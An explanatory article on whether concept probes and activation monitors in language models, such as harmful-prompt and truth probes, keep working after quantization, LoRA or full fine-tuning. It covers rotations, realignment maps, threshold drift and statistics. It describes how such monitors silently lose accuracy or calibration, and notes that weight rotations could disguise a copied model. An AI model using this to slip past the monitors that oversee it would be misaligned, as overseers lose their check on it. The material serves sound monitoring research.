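# Checking whether learned concepts persist when a model is retrained

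## What persistence means, and why two networks cannot be compared directly

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that a simple test on these numbers can often distinguish true sentences from false ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones, and some developers now use such tests to monitor models in service.

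However, developers keep retraining models that are in service. Retraining here means any further change to the weights through training, from a small adjustment to a fresh start. It can leave the pattern that the test reads in place, move it, or destroy it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes an implicit contract behind these monitors, in which the monitor stays frozen while the model changes, and everyone relies on the internal pattern staying in place. Checking whether a concept persists means checking whether that reliance is justified.

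### Activations, probes and steering directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the vector after a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point. This vector is an activation, meaning the numbers a network computes at one layer for one input or one of its tokens. In current models it has several thousand entries. A concept is a property of inputs, or of the model's own behaviour, that people can label. The running example is whether a statement is true.

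In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled thousands of short statements, many of which simply said that a city is in a particular country. They ran the statements through models from LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models, and recorded the activation at the closing punctuation mark, where the model has processed the whole statement. When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the true statements visibly separated from the false ones.

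A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations; *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Most probes discussed here are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight and adds up the products. The resulting score is w·h, where w is the vector of weights and h is the activation, and a high score counts as "true". Since w is a vector in the activation space, people call it a "truth direction". The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The usual alternative is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for fitting yes-or-no classifiers.

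Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the probe has the order backwards. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If retraining shifts all scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the shift can make a monitor with a fixed threshold unreliable.

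Experimenters can also change a model's activations by adding a vector, called a steering direction, to push its behaviour toward a concept. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements and measured how strongly it preferred the word TRUE to the word FALSE. Adding their difference-in-means direction to the activations of false statements moved that preference 77% of the way to its level for true ones. A logistic-regression direction fitted on the same city statements moved it 13% of the way, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models and found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So a probe that survives retraining is poor evidence that the matching steering direction also survives,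 and anyone who relies on both has to check them separately.

A truth probe may also detect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark note that earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". In one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, they found that true and false statements separate along one direction, while the negations of those statements separate along a nearly perpendicular one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might be tracking how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. A persistence check tracks whatever the probe detects, so the test set should include negated sentences and sentences with different structures before any retraining starts.

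### Carried, corresponding, used

Someone who reports that the truth concept survived retraining may mean that the new network still carries the information, that it carries the information in a form that corresponds to the old network's, or that it still uses the information when producing output.

A refitted probe tests whether the new network carries the information. The tester trains it from scratch, with labels, on the new network's activations and scores it on statements it has not seen. The score needs a baseline because a probe can score well without that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which probes beat chance on linguistically meaningless labels, and a probe may also pick up surface features of the text that even an untrained network would pass along. Running the same probe on an untrained network takes little compute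 and shows how much of the score comes from such features. A low score does not prove that the information is lost, since it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Under the strict version of correspondence, a concept has the same direction in the same coordinates in both networks. The test is a frozen probe, which is fitted on the old network and applied unchanged to the new one. The looser version allows a change of coordinates, as long as the same change applies to all activations. Testing it requires a map, a function that turns one network's activations into vectors in the other network's activation space, and the old probe has to work on the mapped vectors. The map must be fitted without the truth labels, because otherwise it could learn to sort statements by truth, which would make it in effect a refitted probe.

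When a frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the network has kept the information but changed its form. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found this in image classifiers that had learned one task after another, where a large part of the fine detail about the first task had become misaligned but was not fully deleted. Some tests depend on both the information surviving and its form staying the same. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial rule-based language, and fine-tuning then dropped some of the rules. The probe is trained only on sequences that follow the kept rules and is tested on sequences with a deleted rule. It can score well only if the network still contains the deleted rules and represents them the same way as the kept ones. A low score doesn't show which condition failed.

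A probe's score, whether the probe is frozen or refitted, does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed this information by repeatedly fitting a probe and deleting the direction it found, until no linear probe did better than 59%. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech in the same way lowered accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting directions can itself lower accuracy, so they also removed an equal number of random directions, which lowered it to 56%. Only the gap between 56% and 12% is evidence that BERT uses parts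 of speech. The phrase result concerns only the last stage of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

Testing whether a retrained network uses a concept therefore requires repeating the intervention on that network, since a result from the old network does not show what the new one does with the same vector. Removing information tests whether the network depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this with activation patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment is similar to patching.

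The claims cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a retrained network can use the concept of truth in an entirely new form, or keep it in exactly the old form without using it.

### A rotation that changes nothing except the probe

Suppose a network's activations at some layer have only two entries. The next layer multiplies both entries by 1 and adds them, and the network answers TRUE if the sum is positive. A probe for truth fitted on this network uses only the first entry, so w = (1, 0).

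Now suppose that retraining rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and rotates the next layer's weights the same way, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Statement | Old activation | Old probe score | New activation | Frozen probe score | Output sum, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
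| "Carne" means "meat" (true) | (3, −1) | 3 | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |
| "Fruta" means "goat" (false) | (−3, −1) | −3 | (1, −3) | 1 | −4 |

For the Tokyo statement, the old network computes 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 and the new one computes (−1)×(−1) + 1×2 = 3. The outputs agree on every row, and they would agree on any other input. The frozen probe was perfect on the old network, but on the new one it ranks only one of the four true-false pairs correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A refitted probe that reads the second entry is perfect again, and so is the old probe if someone first applies a map that turns the new activations back. A turn of 30 degrees would have left all four statements on the right side, while a half turn would have reversed every score and brought the AUROC to 0.

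Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, have the same freedom, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved in *SliceGPT* (2024). They take an orthogonal matrix Q, the general form of a rotation or reflection in any number of dimensions, and multiply it into the weights that write to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They multiply the inverse of Q into the weights that read from the stream, which cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step inside each layer. Because all the layers share the stream, the same Q has to apply from the starting vectors to the final output. Many models rescale the vector by its length between layers (RMSNorm), and a rotation does not change that length. Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries and so treats one direction differently from the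 rest. For these models, Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input, so behavioural testing cannot reveal the change. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) notes that someone who wanted to disguise a copied model could alter its weights in this way without affecting its output.

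Ordinary retraining may do more than rotate a network's representations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) followed probes through continued training and found that rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. The rest required stretching or shearing some directions. Comparing two networks may therefore require a map that is more flexible than a rotation.

### How far different kinds of retraining can move activations

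Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. It involves no new learning and serves as the comparison case. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) measured drift by ranking the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and checking how far the two rankings disagree. The main text reports a drift of 0.74% for quantization to 8 bits and 3.6% for 4 bits. Cosine distances do not change under rotation, so these figures do not capture any rotation. Quantization usually causes little rotation, but *QuaRot* (2024) describes a 4-bit method that deliberately rotates the model before rounding, and a frozen probe on the residual stream would then fail for the reason in the table. Quantization can also change behaviour. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), two 4-bit methods preserved over 99% of the changes fine-tuning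 had made to the weights but still pushed the model's learned preference in opposite directions.

Adapter fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the old weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to chosen weight matrices. This product has low rank (16 in Duan's tests), so it can change a matrix's output in only that many independent directions, though every later layer then works on the changed input. Duan found that frozen probes worked nearly as well after quantization but often failed after LoRA.

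Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Raju compared 23 pairs of models, each a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version, and found an average drift of 25%, with 34% in the Llama family. Continued pretraining can also change every weight. It resumes the original task, typically predicting the next token, on a large new body of text. It usually runs for much longer than fine-tuning, which gives the activations more time to drift.

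Two networks trained from scratch on different data have no common starting point. The entries of their activation vectors therefore have no reason to match, and the vectors may not even have the same number of entries. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, the write-up of a 2022 research sprint, describes networks trained to compress pictures of clothing into two numbers. One network placed shoes in the top left of its space, and another placed them in the bottom right. The scale of the entries can also differ. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per entry, within one class of texts, is about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

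This order describes how far each kind of change can go, but individual cases can break it, since a large LoRA update can change a model more than a light full fine-tune. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in one LoRA condition, seven successive rounds of training moved the activations for mathematics questions by 97% in relative terms. Nearly all of that change was in direction rather than length, and the model's loss on the reference answers improved. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and that it forgets less than full fine-tuning, but not always. The size of the update and the length of training are therefore worth recording alongside the method's name.

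### Two meanings of "no shared training data"

"No shared training data" can describe either the two networks or the map between them. It describes the networks if they learned from different collections of text, and the map if whoever fitted it had no input that both networks had processed. Either condition can hold without the other, and only the second makes the map hard to fit.

Different developers trained Sadeghi and Becker's three models separately. The map between them was still easy to fit, because anyone can run the same neutral sentences through each model and record the activations. These inputs are paired, meaning that for every activation in one network, the tester knows which activation in the other comes from the same text. The sentences don't need truth labels and don't have to come from either training set. With unpaired inputs, each network processes different texts, so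 the tester has two sets of activations and no record of which activation in one corresponds to which in the other.

After a fine-tune the old weights usually still exist, so a developer can get pairs of activations by running some text through both versions and has no reason to use a method for unpaired data. The harder case is when the old model and the texts it processed are both gone and only its stored activations survive. If someone kept the texts, the new model can process them to recreate the pairs, but privacy rules may have required deleting them. Pairs may also be unavailable because two organisations will exchange activations but neither weights nor prompts, or because the networks take different kinds of input, such as images and text, with no captions to link them.

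Without pairs, the tester can only compare the shapes of the two clouds, which can be misleading. In the table above, the old activations of the false statements are mirror images of those of the true ones, (−2, 1) for (2, 1) and (−3, −1) for (3, −1). A map that rotates the new activations back and then flips the sign of the first entry reproduces the old cloud exactly, but it swaps the true and false statements, so every true statement is labeled false.

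## Trying the old probe on the retrained network

The first check needs only the old probe, its labelled statements and both networks, which the tester usually still has after retraining. It doesn't use a map, and most of the computation is running the test statements once through each network.

### The procedure and its outcomes

1. Before retraining starts, set aside labelled test statements that no probe will train on. Choose the layer, the token position and the probe's settings on the old network alone, and write down the largest loss of AUROC that will still count as persistence.
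2. Run the test statements through the old network and score the activations with the old probe.
3. Run the same statements through the retrained network and score them with the same probe, changing nothing. Many probes rescale each entry of the activation before weighting it, and those rescaling constants have to stay as they were too.
4. Train a new probe on the retrained network's activations, with the training statements and settings that produced the old one, and score it on the test statements.

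The input format also has to stay the same. Fine-tuning for conversation usually introduces a chat template, extra tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. If only the new network receives the template, steps 2 and 3 compare different inputs as well as different networks.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The readout survived, since the old direction still separates the classes |
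| Fails | Works | The information moved, and the new network holds it in another form |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| Works | Fails | The refit went wrong, for instance because it had too few labelled examples |

A frozen probe can also score far below 0.5, as it did after the half turn in the earlier example. That result belongs in the second row, because a reversed order contains as much information as the correct one.

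If a concept concerns the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request, the tester has to collect new labels from the retrained network, because retraining can change that behaviour. A probe that still works would appear to have failed if it were scored against the old labels.

### What a refitted probe can learn from its labels

The second row of the table is less secure than it looks. A refitted probe is trained on the labels again, so it can use anything in the new activations that correlates with them. If retraining destroyed the truth direction but most of the false training statements happened to mention Poland, a new probe could still score well by detecting mentions of Poland.

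Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, where they trained probes to read an animal's sex from the activations of image networks that recognise individual animals. Their polar bear videos showed 13 bears, and two of the zoos kept only females, so a probe could get the sex of even an unseen bear from the enclosure in the background. To prevent this, they tested probes on a zoo left out of training. The best AUROC was a perfect 1.0, but this test covered only two bears.

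The shortcut can also come from the network itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to guard a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes identified a copy's word from its activations with almost perfect accuracy, even when the prompt was unrelated to the word. But activations from the same copies were in both the probes' training and test data, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, the probes may have learned to recognise each copy by some general trace of its fine-tuning.

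Testing the probe on whole groups left out of its training, such as another zoo or another sentence structure, removes some of these shortcuts. Comparing the old and refitted probes statement by statement also helps, because if both detect the same thing, they should misclassify mostly the same statements. A later section covers the controls with random networks and shuffled labels. A stronger test is to get the old probe working again without using any new labels.

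### How often frozen probes fail

Duan ran the frozen half of the procedure on a large scale, with two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four concepts. One detected harmful prompts, and another personal information in a text, such as names or numbers. A third separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in examples that Duan wrote from templates. The fourth, "refusal-compliance", separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Each probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on random subsamples of the training data.

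Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety, and for rewriting texts to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights, and the last was a safety adapter trained on top of a 4-bit model (QLoRA). Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and probe version, which Duan calls cells.

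Before the full run, Duan set two thresholds for damage. A loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC counted as a "big drop", and a final AUROC below 0.70 counted as an "operational failure", whatever the starting AUROC. Only probes that started at 0.75 or higher were eligible, and all 2,520 cells met that condition.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
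| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits on loading | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast does not depend on the exact limit. When Duan moved it anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter should hardly change what the model computes, and the merged adapters gave nearly the same results as the separate ones. So the damage comes from the changed weights, not from how the model is served.

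The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight training runs, four for each model, because the merged adapters are copies. The five versions of each probe also share their test items. Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, and the median changes stayed within 0.024 of each other, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. Still, the 43% figure describes these adapters and probes, and other fine-tunes could have quite different rates.

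Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Duan suggests that personal information may be fragile because it is a narrow property, close to the surface of the text, and because some of the fine-tunes directly retrained how the model handles such text. But the safety fine-tunes left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, so Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not break the probe for it. The labels weaken that conclusion a little, because they describe the prompts and not whether the model refused.

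A fixed limit of 0.05 also allows a larger relative increase in errors for a strong probe than for a weak one. The median refusal-compliance probe started at an AUROC of 0.993, so it put 0.7% of pairs in the wrong order. That share could grow to eight times its size before the loss counted as a big drop. The median privacy probe started at 0.848, with 15% of pairs in the wrong order, and an increase of a third in that share was enough to count. At the medians, the share of wrongly ordered pairs grew by about 70% for refusal-compliance and about 60% for privacy, so the two concepts may be closer in fragility than 8% and 57% suggest. The privacy probes still ended up much weaker, with 28% of them below 0.70 and none of the refusal-compliance probes that low.

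Duan also tried to predict the losses from facts available before the update is evaluated, such as the concept, the layer, the kind of update and how well the old probe separated the classes. For kinds of update the predictor was not trained on, its ranking of the cells correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for simple averages over similar cells. For a model it was not trained on, it improved on the averages by only 0.03, less than the 0.05 Duan had required beforehand. Someone with many probes could use such a ranking to decide which to check first, but it cannot replace checking them.

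### Restoring the old probe without labels

Duan refitted the probe on the updated model in 42 cells, and the median refit recovered 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. For the reasons above, this alone does not show that the new probes detect the same thing as the old ones.

Duan's second repair is better evidence because it keeps the old probe. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models. For each combination of model, update and layer, Duan then used the paired activations to fit a matrix A that maps the updated activations back into the original space. The old probe scored Ah′, where h′ is the updated model's activation. Duan used separate prompts for fitting A and for testing. Duan does not name the fitting method, so A may be a rotation or something more flexible. The method is "label-free" in that it needs no concept labels, but it does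 need activations from both models on the same prompts.

The test covered 216 cells. In 105 of them the frozen probe had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. These included 51 of the 54 privacy cells and 9 of the 54 refusal-compliance cells. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the results for two concepts were much better than it required. The best realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 on the original model, and the harmfulness probes also returned to their old level. When Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting, or used a random rotation in place of A, the probes did worse than with no repair, so the gain depends on matching each activation with the right partner.

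Duan fitted A without labels, so if an old probe works on the mapped activations, the new model still encodes the information the probe detects.

### Information that moved and information that was lost

Continued training can move information much further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes matched to a network partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps in all three runs. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) restored their original performance. Fitting the map required about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The same kind of map also worked between networks that started from different random weights.

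The earlier finding that a rotation recovers about half of the drift comes from only three pairs of networks, and only one of those pairs compared a network with its own later state. In those pairs, changes confined to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, and non-rotational changes in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly everything. The study measured drift only in networks with at most 160 million parameters, so the figure may be different in large models.

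The same study also produced cases where information was actually lost. It trained small networks on simple made-up stories, each with a known character, place and object, and added a training goal that pulled every activation toward an imperfect reconstruction of itself. Whatever the reconstruction left out then faded from the activations. Both old and freshly trained probes failed, so a linear map could not restore the lost information. The networks still predicted text as well as before, so the loss did not show in their ordinary performance.

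Information was lost more slowly in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In an earlier phase of training, extra linear outputs had forced the model to keep a linearly readable record of whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. Training then continued without those outputs, and new probes were fitted at each stage. Their AUROC for these words fell from above 0.98 to about 0.84 after 250 steps and about 0.80 after 2,000. In a comparison model that had never had the extra outputs, it stayed at about 0.78 throughout. A frozen probe's score would also have fallen, but that score alone could not have shown whether the model was losing the information or encoding it differently. The result comes from a single run and covers only information that a linear probe can read.

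### Why the angle between directions can mislead

A tester with an old and a refitted probe might compare their directions instead of their scores. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Nolting and colleagues compared DINOv3, a general image network, before and after fine-tuning it to tell individual gorillas apart. Probes could predict a gorilla's sex about equally well from either version, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on animals that the fine-tuned network had never seen. The cosine between the two versions' sex directions fell steadily through the network, from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. But a probe trained on one version worked well on the other without retraining in most layers, and got clearly worse only near the output. In the middle layers, the cosine therefore suggested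 a larger change than the probe's performance did.

This can happen because two weight vectors can differ greatly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and still rank the inputs almost identically. Even two probes trained on different samples from the same network may point in different directions, so the cosine between such a pair is the right baseline for the comparison. Two random directions in this network's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so even 0.25 indicates some shared structure. The frozen probe's AUROC needs none of this interpretation, because it directly measures how well the old probe works on the retrained network.

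### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The checks so far have used AUROC, which does not depend on the alarm threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what AUROC can miss. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts on open models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they applied each probe and its threshold, unchanged, to a published successor of the model it was trained on.

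In their 18 main comparisons, no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria. The thresholds transferred much less well. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of benign prompts that the probe flagged, at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. The fall of more than half came with the next release of that instruction-tuned model, where the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC went only from 0.978 to 0.973.

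Eight of the ten rises occurred in the first set of comparisons, which mostly paired base models with their instruction-tuned versions and gave both plain text. The second set mostly compared instruction-tuned models with their successors and used the models' chat templates. Shire and Kim therefore cannot tell whether the kind of update or the input format explains the difference.

Most of the change in false alarms came from changes in the average and spread of benign prompts' scores. In a test whose criteria Shire and Kim had recorded in advance, a calculation from these two quantities matched the actual change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons. The operator can therefore correct the false-alarm rate by keeping the benign prompts that set the threshold and running them through the new model. If the probe no longer flags 1% of them, the operator moves the threshold until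 it does. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false-alarm rate on other prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first set of comparisons. Moving the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. On the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, against 40% before the update.

This step is still needed after realigning the activations. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, one fitted by regression and the other restricted to rotations and reflections. Both preserved the AUROC, but the false-alarm rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the regression map and in 13 with the restricted map. Shire and Kim also cite work by Bakker and Louizos, according to which anchor-based probes, which measure how similar an activation is to those of fixed reference inputs, hold up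 better after updates.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA themselves, in nine runs. The median AUROC loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's median for LoRA. They could not explain the gap because the models, data and probes all differed. Training on safety data moved the thresholds far more than training on general instructions. The damage was greater after 25 steps than after 100 or 400, so a probe needs checking after a short fine-tune as much as after a long one.

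### How large a loss the test can rule out

A finding of "no significant drop" does not show that the concept persists, because the test set may be too small to detect a drop. To claim persistence, the tester needs a confidence interval for the change in AUROC that lies entirely above a tolerance chosen before the test, such as −0.05. Non-inferiority drug trials use the same reasoning to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

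The uncertainty of a single AUROC follows from a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the standard error SE satisfies

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₀ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random positive examples both score above one random negative example, and Q₀ the probability that one positive scores above two negatives. These estimates assume a particular shape for the score distributions, so the result is approximate.

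With A = 0.85 and 150 examples of each class, about the size of Duan's larger test sets, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₀ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. The numerator is 11.33 and the denominator is 22,500, which gives a standard error of 0.0224. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of A, or about 0.81 to 0.89.

The standard error of the change in AUROC between two networks depends on whether both were tested on the same items. If each had its own test set, the two errors would be independent, and the standard error of the change would be √2 × 0.0224 = 0.032. The interval would then extend 0.062 to each side, so even if the measured AUROC had not changed, we could not rule out a loss of 0.05.

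If both networks score the same items, much of this error cancels. A sample with unusually many easy statements raises both AUROCs, and subtracting them removes the effect. If the two AUROCs have equally large errors with correlation r, the standard error of the change is 0.0224 × √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.8 this is 0.014, and the interval extends only 0.028 to each side. The table applies these formulas to invented results, with a tolerance of 0.05 and r = 0.8 wherever the items are the same.

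| Test set | Change in AUROC | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Loss of 0.05 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 + 150, different items for each network | 0.00 | −0.062 to 0.062 | No | No |
| 150 + 150, same items | 0.00 | −0.028 to 0.028 | No | Yes |
| 150 + 150, same items | −0.03 | −0.058 to −0.002 | Yes | No |
| 1,500 + 1,500, same items | −0.015 | −0.024 to −0.006 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the drop is real but too small to matter, provided the tolerance was well chosen. With 150 examples of each class, the test can confirm persistence only if the measured loss is below about 0.022. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many examples.

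The correlation has to be estimated from the data, and it will be lower after a heavy retraining than after a light one. Testers usually account for it with a paired bootstrap, as Shire and Kim did. The tester draws a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, keeping each item's old and new scores together. The tester then computes both AUROCs and their difference, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

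If items come in groups, the bootstrap has to resample whole groups. Nolting and colleagues had tens of thousands of gorilla photographs, but their test set for sex contained only 21 animals. Predictions for photographs of the same gorilla are mostly right or wrong together, so the number of animals limits the precision of the estimate far more than the number of photographs. Statements written from the same template cause the same problem.

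A test set large enough to estimate AUROC can be far too small to set or check a threshold. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts will flag one or two out of 150, which is too few to tell whether the rate has doubled. With 1,000 prompts the expected count is 10, and chance alone can easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Shire and Kim used 5,000 benign prompts to set each threshold in their second set of comparisons and another 6,000 to test it.

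These intervals all describe one retrained network. They account for variation from sampling the test items, but not for variation between training runs with different random seeds. To claim that a fine-tuning method preserves a concept, a researcher has to retrain the network several times and treat each run as one observation.

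## Mapping between networks with the same test inputs

If a frozen probe fails because retraining rotated or stretched the activations, a map between the two activation spaces can undo the change. To fit this map from paired inputs, as Duan did, the tester runs each unlabelled text through both networks and records its activation h in the old network and h′ in the new one. It is better evidence of correspondence if the old probe works after a rigid map than if it works only after a flexible one.

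### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes is the most rigid of the usual methods. The tester first centres each network's activations on zero by subtracting their average, then finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the sum of ‖h′ − Qh‖² over all texts.

This problem has an exact solution. Q does not change the length of a vector, so

‖h′ − Qh‖² = ‖h′‖² + ‖h‖² − 2 h′·Qh

and only the last term depends on Q. The best Q therefore makes the sum of h′·Qh as large as possible. The tester collects the pairs in a matrix C = Σ h′hᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of h′ times the j-th entry of h, summed over the texts. Singular value decomposition, a standard routine, writes this matrix as C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum to maximise then equals s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + …, where the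 z's are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix UᵀQV. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when UᵀQV is the identity matrix, which means that Q = UVᵀ.

In the earlier example, retraining turned each activation (a, b) into (−b, a). The four old activations were (2, 1), (3, −1), (−2, 1) and (−3, −1), which already average zero. Multiplying each new activation by the transpose of its old one and summing the results gives a matrix C with rows (0, −4) and (26, 0). Its singular values are 26 and 4, and Q = UVᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn. Computing Q requires no truth labels, and turning the new activations back with Qᵀ makes the frozen probe perfect again.

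Procrustes corrects for rotations and reflections, and subtracting the averages corrects for shifts. Adding a scaling factor can correct for a difference in overall scale. The method cannot stretch some directions more than others, which matters because rotation recovered only about half of the drift in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. If there are fewer texts than entries in each activation vector, the data leave part of Q undetermined. When the two networks have different widths, Sadeghi and Becker use a variant that places the smaller space inside the larger one.

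### Fitting an affine map

An affine map multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds a constant vector b. Ridge regression chooses the M and b that minimise

Σ ‖h′ − Mh − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and α sets how strongly the method penalises large entries. For centred activations the solution is M = C(Σ hhᵀ + αI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and b then lines up the averages. The tester tries several values of α and keeps the one that best predicts the activations of texts left out of the fit.

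An affine map can rotate, stretch, shear and shift activations, and it can connect networks of different widths, but it cannot capture a nonlinear relationship between the old and new activations. It also needs more data because it has more weights to fit. An activation in LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so predicting each entry of the other network's activation takes 4,096 weights. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts and used another 3,200 to choose α.

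Regression also makes mapped activations vary less than real ones, because its predictions stay close to the average for any entry that the other network's activation predicts poorly. This reduced variation may be why the regression map in Shire and Kim's experiments missed the false-alarm target more often than the map limited to rotations and reflections.

### Describing inputs by their distances to anchors

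Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, do not require a fitted map between the networks. The tester picks a set of texts, called anchors, and runs them through both networks. The tester then describes each new input by its distances to the anchors within the same network. With 300 anchors, this gives 300 numbers in either network, regardless of the width of the activations. A probe trained on these numbers in the old network can run unchanged on those from the new one.

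*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses the angle between two activations as the distance. In the quarter-turn example, the angle between the Tokyo statement, (2, 1), and the "carne" statement, (3, −1), is 45 degrees. After the turn, the two activations are (−1, 2) and (1, 3), and the angle is still 45 degrees.

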